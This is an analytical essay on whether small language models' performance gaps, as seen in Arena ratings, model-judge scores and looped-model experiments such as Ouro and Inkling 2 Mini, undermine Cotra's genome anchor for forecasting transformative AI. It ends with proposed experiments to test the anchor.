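Arena's rankings may also exaggerate the lead of the big companies' models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that a few companies could test many private versions of a model on Arena and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Arena also showed closed models to voters more often than open ones and removed fewer closed models. By the paper's estimate, Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open models together received just under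 30%.

Arena data are valuable for training. When Singh and colleagues increased their share of a small model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A developer with more of these data can do much better with Arena's voters without increasing the model's parameter count.

Arena replied that every developer can submit as many models for testing as it likes, so it is not unfair to the others if one company tests more. It also disputed some of the paper's figures, including the share of open models. Equal access is a better defence against the charge of favouritism than against the charge of distortion, because the best score from many attempts is biased upwards even when every developer is allowed to make them.

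Luck alone adds little to a rating, though. If 27 versions were equally good and each measured rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest-rated version would score about 20 points too high on average. That equals 3 percentage points of the vote, and new votes after release would gradually remove it. Tuning a model to voters' tastes can raise its rating more. Mark Zuckerberg said in an interview, quoted by Willison, that the released version of Llama 4 was not tuned for Arena and therefore ranked lower than the version Meta had entered. Some of the 222 points between Granite 4.1 8B and Gemini 4 Carbon could come from such tuning, but nobody has measured how many.

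### Model judges in place of voters

Collecting votes is slow, so developers often use another language model as the judge. LLM Stats' *Arena Hard* describes a test in which GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 judge answers to 500 difficult prompts, and reports a 98.6% correlation with human rankings. A model's score is roughly the share of comparisons it wins against a fixed baseline.

On version 2 of this test, *Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026) reports a score of 73.2 for a 3-billion-parameter model from the Chinese team Nanbeige. The same table gives 34.9 for Qwen3-4B-2507, 56.0 for Qwen3-32B and 62.3 for Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. *Nanbeige4-3B Technical Report* (2025) gave 60.0 for the previous model, so the team gained 13 points within months without adding parameters.

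These scores may not match human preferences. If the Nanbeige model's 73.2% and Qwen3-32B's 56.0% are read as win rates, the Nanbeige model is 133 rating points ahead. Arena's voters rank Qwen3-32B 234th, between Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 3 12B, which implies a rating of around 1,360. A 133-point lead would therefore give the Nanbeige model about 1,490, placing it just outside the top 15, next to Claude Opus 4.7. That is hard to believe of a model with 3 billion parameters, and Arena does not seem to have rated it.

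Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, a larger model, has the highest score in LLM Stats' *Arena-Hard v2* list, at 86.2%, which would put it 276 points above Qwen3-32B. On Arena, its two versions rank 183rd and 194th, and the ratings of nearby models imply a lead of less than 100 points. Part of the discrepancy is to be expected, since a test made only of hard prompts should spread models further apart than everyday prompts do. But all 16 scores in the list come from the models' own developers.

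*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) compared seven model judges with human voters on technical prompts from Arena. Before a correction for the number of features tested, all seven responded differently from people to an answer's length and to bold text. The differences were smallest for GPT-4.1, one of Arena-Hard's judges. A high correlation across existing models doesn't rule out such biases, and it may weaken once developers train models to score well with similar judges. Nanbeige's score is good evidence that training can greatly improve how a 3-billion-parameter model does with a model judge, but much weaker evidence that people would prefer the model to one ten times its size.

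### What ratings show about training and size

Google's Gemma models allow a comparison at nearly fixed size. These are their Arena ratings from spring 2026:

| Model | Released | Parameters | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | February 2024 | 2.5 billion | 1,118 |
| Gemma 2 2B | July 2024 | 2.6 billion | 1,221 |
| Gemma 7B | February 2024 | 8.5 billion | 1,167 |
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 9.2 billion | 1,277 |
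| Gemma 3n E4B | mid-2025 | about 8 billion | 1,328 |
| Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | 27 billion | 1,298 |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 27 billion | 1,374 |
| Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | 31 billion | 1,461 |

Ratings rose for models of every size. Those of models with 8 to 9 billion parameters rose by 161 points in about 16 months, enough for the newest to win 72% of votes against the oldest.

Adding parameters within one generation helped less. Gemma 3 4B scored 1,308, the 12-billion model 1,349 and the 27-billion model 1,374, a gain of 66 points for almost seven times the size. At that rate, a tenfold increase in parameters would add 80 points, about as much as the 87-point gain from Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B. These figures don't isolate the effects of training and size, because Gemma 4 used thinking and Google trained the larger Gemma 3 models on more text. In the Granite 4.2 family, the 3-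 and 8-billion models rank 305th and 304th, and the 30-billion model ranks 246th. Llama 4 Maverick, with about 400 billion parameters in total, ranks below Gemma 3 12B.

If each tenfold increase in parameters adds 80 points, Granite 4.1 8B would need about 5 trillion parameters to match Gemini 4 Carbon through size alone. Google doesn't publish Carbon's parameter count, but if it is below 5 trillion, better training must account for part of Carbon's lead.

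Small models have not caught up, because the leaders improved too. According to Arena, the average rating of the top five models rose from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500 less than three years later, a gain of more than 160 points a year. The Gemma models with 8 to 9 billion parameters gained about 120 points a year over a shorter period. Granite 4.1 8B, from 2026, is rated no higher than Gemma 3n E4B was, so the available ratings show no progress at this size since mid-2025. That could be because they don't include the newest Qwen and Gemma models.

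Small models have improved considerably. The original GPT-4 from March 2023 now ranks 307th, two places below Granite 4.2 3B. In creative writing, GPT-4 still ranks 33 places above Granite 4.2 3B, but 20 places below Gemma 3 4B.

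## What the gaps say about a genome-sized parameter count

A gap between small models and the frontier counts against the genome anchor only if a transformative AI would need the missing ability and small models lack it because they have too few parameters. The anchor also describes a system that computes far more than any small model and trains very differently, so its assumptions besides parameter count matter too.

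### Cotra's assumptions

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, one with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. She made six estimates from different biological quantities, and the genome anchor is one of them.

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and takes 2 bits to record, so the genome holds 6 billion bits, or 750 million bytes. Cotra assumed about one parameter per byte. She reasoned that evolution searched among compact genomes that build large brains, a much smaller space than all possible large brains, and that researchers might be able to do the same. She treated 750 million parameters as the middle of a wide range, from about 750,000 to 750 billion.

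She calculated the training requirement as

training compute = F · H · K · P^α

F is the number of operations per subjective second, the processing that corresponds to one second of a person's thinking. Cotra put F at about 10¹⁶, ten times her central estimate for the human brain. H is the effective horizon, which Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* describes as the amount of data needed to tell whether a change to the system made it better or worse. K · P^α is the number of data points that a model with P parameters needs. For the genome anchor, Cotra assumed a horizon of 1 to 32 subjective years, averaging about 5, because she thought the system might have to learn how to learn, as evolved organisms did over whole generations.

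The median result is 3 × 10³³ operations. At 10¹⁶ operations a second and five years per data point, that comes to about 2 billion data points, or roughly 10 billion years of experience.

Current small models get far less training than this. Pre-training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so LFM2.5-2.6B's 34 trillion tokens required about 5 × 10²³ operations, almost six billion times fewer than Cotra's median. At the reading speed she used for GPT-3's training text, 34 trillion tokens would take about 360,000 years to read. The horizon is also much shorter, because the model gets immediate feedback on each token it predicts.

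Cotra gave the genome anchor a weight of about 10%, and she doubted its most literal reading, in which researchers design a model with about 750 million parameters. She found it more plausible that the genome indicates how many multi-year episodes an ordinary neural network needs, with shorter tasks that use less compute making up the rest of its training. That network could be enormous, and her central estimate for an ordinary one was 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. The performance of few-billion-parameter models has no bearing on this second reading, which seems to account for most of the 10%.

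In a 2022 update, she moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because a model might not need to learn how to learn over such long episodes. That possibility makes the genome anchor's long horizon less plausible. Her original report had assumed that better algorithms would halve the anchor's training requirement every three years. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a later finding that she underestimated the annual growth of effective compute, which combines spending, cheaper hardware and other factors. That error affects when the training becomes affordable, but not how many parameters the system needs.

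### Millions of passes per second

An ordinary model with 750 million parameters can't easily use as much computation as the anchor requires. At about two operations per parameter, it uses 1.5 billion operations per token, so it would have to run about 6.7 million times per subjective second to reach the anchor's 10¹⁶ operations. Even matching Cotra's estimate for the brain itself, 10¹⁵, would take about 670,000 runs.

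People read about four words, or roughly five tokens, a second. At that speed, a model using 10¹⁶ operations a second would run more than a million times for each token. It would do about 2.7 million operations per parameter for each token, compared with two in an ordinary model.

Cotra doubted the literal reading mainly because of this mismatch. She argued that if designs with so few parameters relative to their computation were easy to find, researchers would already be using them, because a model with fewer parameters needs less training data. She also saw little evidence that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting parameters, could find a good model among such designs.

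The failures of today's small models therefore give good reason to doubt that a conventional language model with 750 million parameters could be transformative, but Cotra never thought that likely. They are much weaker evidence about a model that uses each parameter a million times more often.

### Looped models

Looped models, which run the same layers several times for each token, are a small step towards such a design. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two of them, Ouro 1.4B and Ouro 2.6B, on 7.7 trillion tokens. The smaller has 24 layers and the larger has 48. Both can run all their layers four times, so a token can pass through 96 layers in the smaller model and 192 in the larger.

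Easy tokens don't need all four loops. After each loop, a small extra component called an exit gate gives a probability λ of stopping there. The probability of stopping exactly at loop t is

p(t) = λₜ · (1 − λ₁) · … · (1 − λₜ₋₁)

and the model stops once the sum of these probabilities reaches a chosen threshold. If λ is 0.2 after the first loop and 0.5 after the second, the sum is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 after two loops, enough for a threshold of 0.5. Without a correction, training tends to make the gate always choose the last loop, because the loops it favours get more practice and improve further. Zhu and colleagues added a term to the training objective that favours spreading the probability over several loops. On MMLU, Ouro 1.4B scores about 66% with an average of 2.5 loops and 67% with all four.

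Before post-training, the Ouro models do about as well as Qwen3 models with three times as many parameters:

| Test | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3 4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.4 | 73.2 | 74.6 | 76.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 71.0 | 71.0 | 80.5 | 77.7 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 78.9 | 72.9 | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 82.4 | 59.6 | 90.9 | 62.3 |
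| HumanEval (programming) | 74.4 | 77.4 | 78.7 | 84.8 |

The Ouro models trained on about a fifth as many tokens as the Qwen3 models, but they use more computation per token. With four loops, Ouro 1.4B does about 40% more computation per token than Qwen3 4B (4 × 1.4 billion parameters, compared with 4 billion), so looping reduces the number of parameters needed but increases computation.

Ouro's large leads on MATH500 may come partly from its training data, because its last pre-training stage included many worked solutions. After further training in written reasoning, Ouro 2.6B scores slightly higher than Qwen3 8B on OlympiadBench (76.4 to 75.3). But it scores 50.3 on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest, below both Qwen3 8B (66.7) and Qwen3 4B (51.3).

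Adding loops doesn't help indefinitely. Zhu and colleagues began training with eight loops but reduced the number to four when the loss became unstable. Running a finished model for more loops than it used in training generally makes it worse. The reasoning version of Ouro 2.6B scores 76% on OlympiadBench with four loops and 39% with eight.

### Storing knowledge and using it

Zhu and colleagues tested what looping improves by training tiny models of 1 to 40 million parameters on invented biographies, which gave details such as each person's birth date, university and employer. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter with or without loops, so looping did not increase how many facts they could store.

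Looping did help models combine what they knew. In another experiment, small networks had to work out nested arithmetic expressions without writing down any steps. On the longest expressions, a two-layer network got 7.5% right when it ran once and 78% when it looped six times. An ordinary 12-layer network, which does as much computation as the looped network but has six times as many layers, got 35%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a looped model can learn a procedure once and reuse it, while an ordinary network may have to learn it separately in several layers.

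They also proved that a simplified network can follow a chain of facts, such as who taught a given person's teacher, using a number of loops that grows only with the logarithm of the chain's length. This is because each loop can join the paths found so far and double their length. The proof doesn't cover the kind of attention that language models use.

A larger looped model shows a similar division between knowledge and reasoning. Inkling 2 Mini, which Thinking Machines released in November 2026, runs 12 of its 24 layers three times. Despite its name, it stores 26.4 billion parameters. According to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), 3.4 billion of them are active per token, or 5.4 billion counting each repeated use. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) gives it 20 on the Intelligence Index, level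 with Qwen3.8 27B, while using roughly a third of the computation.

Thinking Machines also trained a research model that can run with different numbers of loops. More loops improved its scores on long-context tests, including MRCR, but not on AA-Omniscience or other tests of factual knowledge. Small models may therefore struggle to tell similar passages apart partly because they do too little computation per token. Without writing out its reasoning, the research model could complete tasks that take a person 37 seconds when it used three passes, up from 16 seconds with one. On a test of step-by-step reasoning, it kept improving up to ten loops, twice as many as it trained with, so a decline like Ouro's beyond the trained depth is not inevitable. These are the developer's own results.

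### How far looping is from the anchor

Ouro does about eight operations per parameter for each token, still a tiny fraction of the 2.7 million that the genome anchor implies. Computation over a whole task is also low compared with Cotra's estimate for the brain. Inkling 2 Mini writes about 152,000 tokens per task on the Intelligence Index. With 5.4 billion parameters and two operations per parameter for each token, that takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ operations, which a brain would perform in 1.6 seconds by Cotra's estimate.

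The true figure is higher because the model also has to read its input. Artificial Analysis puts the cost at $0.59 per task, including about $0.08 for written tokens. At $0.15 per million tokens, the rest would pay for at most 3.4 million tokens of new input. Including all of these would bring the total to just under 40 seconds of a brain's computation, not counting the model's attention computation, for a task that takes the model nine minutes.

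*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) gives some idea of what further loops might add. It looped a four-layer model up to 12 times and found that accuracy rises with the logarithm of the total depth D:

accuracy = α · log D + β

Ordinary models with more layers follow the same kind of curve, in which each doubling of depth adds the same number of percentage points to accuracy. On simple reasoning tasks, extra depth from looping had 1.19 times the effect of extra depth from new layers. Going from four passes per token to the anchor's million or more would take about 18 doublings. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, and no experiment has come near that many passes, so the formula can't show how accurate a model would be at that depth.

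### Tests of a learner

The genome anchor also treats the genome as a description of something that learns. In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador pointed out that a genome is far too small to specify every connection in a brain. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and at least 10¹⁴ connections, and identifying the neuron at the other end of each connection takes about 37 bits (log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37). The full list would need at least 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome holds. The genome must therefore contain compact rules for wiring a brain, a constraint Zador called the genomic bottleneck. He argued that these rules give animals many innate abilities and prepare them to learn others quickly.

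A model with a genome-sized parameter count would start out more like a newborn than an adult, so missing facts are poor evidence against the anchor. Li cites an estimate that memorising all of Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters. A genome-sized model would therefore have to look up most facts, however well it reasoned.

Weak knowledge of particular languages is also little evidence against a genome-sized parameter count, since people learn languages such as Northern Kurdish after birth. Failing to learn a language from a modest amount of text is more relevant, because children learn from far less language than models get in training. But even the largest Gemma 3 model scored close to chance on Erzya. Since more parameters have not fixed this weakness, it is not a reason to think that a learner needs more of them.

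Following instructions and judging one's own knowledge are better tests of the anchor, because they require few stored facts. Small models have improved a great deal at both without getting larger, which is mild evidence in its favor.

The results that are hardest to reconcile with the anchor come from long tasks and unfamiliar problems. A system that learns over years must keep track of a goal, find what it learned earlier and work out rules that nobody taught it. The Tiny Recursive Model shows that rules about coloured grids can be learned with very few parameters. But no small model is known to have mastered unfamiliar games as GPT-6 Astra has, and small agents still fail most terminal tasks that need many dependent steps.

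Even these failures may have another explanation. A person stores what they learn in the brain's connections, separately from the genome. A small model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so they must hold both its ability to learn and everything it already knows. When such a model fails to repair a program, it may lack knowledge of the software that a lifelong learner would have picked up on the job.

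Models can learn within a context, and the memory they use for this can be large. Qwen3.5-4B's key-value cache exceeds the genome's 750 million bytes after about 23,000 tokens. But the model loses what it learned when the context is cleared, unless the harness saves notes. No current small model accumulates experience over years, so nobody has tested the kind of learner the anchor describes.

The same point weakens the evidence for the anchor. VibeThinker-3B solves new contest problems after training on a great many similar ones, which shows that the finished skill fits into 3 billion parameters, but a human student learns it from far fewer exercises. Most successful small models also have two to thirteen times the anchor's central value of 750 million parameters, so they support the upper half of Cotra's range better than that central value.

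### Bytes, parameters and development

The choice of one parameter per byte is somewhat arbitrary. Other ways of matching a model to the genome's 6 billion bits give different counts:

| Basis of comparison | Equivalent number of parameters |
|---|---|
| One parameter per byte, as Cotra assumed | 750 million |
| Memory, with 16 bits per parameter | 375 million |
| Memory, with 4 bits per parameter | 1.5 billion |
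| Storage of facts, at 2 to 4 bits per parameter | 1.5–3 billion |

The last comparison makes today's small models look closer to genome-sized than their parameter counts suggest. But much of the genome probably has nothing to do with the brain. Only about a tenth of it shows signs of having been preserved by natural selection, and some of that tenth builds other organs. Cotra acknowledged that a more careful estimate would have to account for this. All of these adjustments are small compared with the three orders of magnitude she allowed on either side of her estimate.

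Brain development poses a more serious problem for the comparison. Cells follow the genome's instructions over many years to grow a brain, which then does the thinking. A language model computes with the same parameters that training adjusts. A synapse may therefore be a better counterpart to a parameter than a byte of DNA. Cotra's central estimate for ordinary neural networks, 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, roughly fits this view because it is similar to the number of synapses in a brain.

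A defender of the genome anchor can reply that most of the information needed to build a learner must be in the genome, because the chemistry of a cell supplies little that is specific to brains. If so, a compact description of a capable learner exists. We would still need to work out how to find such a description by training and how to expand it into a working system.

In 2024, Zador and colleagues showed on a small scale that this kind of expansion can work. They trained small networks to generate the parameters of larger ones, compressing the larger networks by several orders of magnitude. The generated networks could approach the performance of fully trained ones without any training of their own. These were standard networks for tasks much simpler than general conversation or agent work.

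A model built this way would have two parameter counts, one for the compact description and one for the network that runs, and only the description would need to be genome-sized. Current small models have to fit everything into a small running network, so they are a stricter test than the biological argument requires.

### Whether biology can supply a number

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach of biological anchors in a 2021 essay. He argued that AI systems use resources so differently from brains that we can't use biological quantities to predict what AI will need. For example, a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI would arrive once computers could draw 20 watts. He also noted that in 1988 Hans Moravec had used estimates of the brain's computing power to predict human-level AI by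 about 2010.

The history of small models supports part of this objection. Better training recipes have greatly raised reasoning scores at a fixed parameter count, so a given level of ability doesn't require a fixed number of parameters. A future algorithm could need far more than 750 million parameters or far fewer. The objection is strongest against using the genome to set a forecast's central value. It is less effective against the weaker claim that a compact learner is possible, because that claim doesn't depend on AI developing as brains did.

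Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, arrived at a similar parameter count without using biology. In 2025 he proposed a "cognitive core", a model with a few billion parameters that gives up most encyclopaedic knowledge to focus on reasoning and tool use. It might recognise a medieval king's name but would look up the dates of his reign. In a later interview, he suggested that even a billion parameters could be enough for a very good core, perhaps in 20 years, because he said current models use most of their capacity to memorise web text, much of it worthless.

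Looping experiments make Karpathy's proposal more plausible, because looping improves reasoning without adding room for facts. Inkling 2 Mini also partly follows the proposal. Thinking Machines acknowledges that the model's factual knowledge is ordinary for its size, but reports that it makes up for this by searching and scores highest among similarly sized open models on tests such as BrowseComp. The model still has many times more parameters than Karpathy's core would.

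Separating reasoning from knowledge may be harder than the proposal suggests. A model needs some knowledge to decide what to look up and to recognise a bad source. Someone who doesn't know that a disease exists won't search for it by name. Developers would have to find out how much knowledge good judgement requires, and it could be more than a billion parameters can hold.

The cognitive core would also have to run on a personal computer, with far less computation than Cotra assumed. Its success would be stronger evidence for a small parameter count than her anchor requires, but its failure wouldn't rule one out, because a model with the same number of parameters and much more computation might still succeed.

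### Evidence that would change the estimate

Cotra's own argument against the anchor contains a test that researchers could now attempt. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's, so by the same logic 750 million parameters should be enough for a mouse-like learner. She assumed that a model running at 10¹¹ operations a second could learn new video games about as well as a person. With one hour-long episode of training per parameter, the total is

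10¹¹ × 3,600 × 7.5 × 10⁸ = 2.7 × 10²³ operations

which she expected to cost $2.25 million. Researchers had tried to build models that learn such skills within minutes, and in 2020 none could. Cotra considered this substantial evidence against the anchor.

GPT-6 Astra has learned to play unfamiliar games efficiently, but its size is unknown. A mouse-sized test would take an amount of computation comparable to LFM2.5-2.6B's pre-training. At 10¹¹ operations a second, a model with 750 million parameters would run about 67 times a second, enough for a design with four loops per token, like Ouro's, to process about 17 tokens a second. Finding enough varied games would be harder than supplying the computation, since the test would need 750 million hours of play, or about 86,000 years.

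If such a model learned new games as quickly as people do, a genome-sized parameter count would become much more credible. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the games or the training method might be the cause. If a model with 50 billion parameters then succeeded after the same training, that would count heavily against the anchor, especially if more loops didn't help the smaller model.

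A second experiment could separate the effect of parameters from that of computation. Researchers would use the same text to train a 1-billion-parameter model that runs through its layers eight times per token and an 8-billion-parameter model that runs through them once. The two would do about the same computation per token. Both would then learn an invented trade, with its own tools and rules, and keep notes as they worked. Every fact they needed would be in a searchable manual, so the larger model couldn't do better just by remembering more.

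If the looped model learned as quickly as the larger model and stayed as reliable over thousands of steps, the larger model's extra parameters would seem to matter mainly for knowledge, and we should be more confident in a genome-sized count. If the larger model instead kept its lead across several training recipes, and more loops no longer improved the looped model, the lead would have to come from something other than stored facts or computation per token. That would be direct evidence that learning itself takes more parameters than the genome anchor allows.
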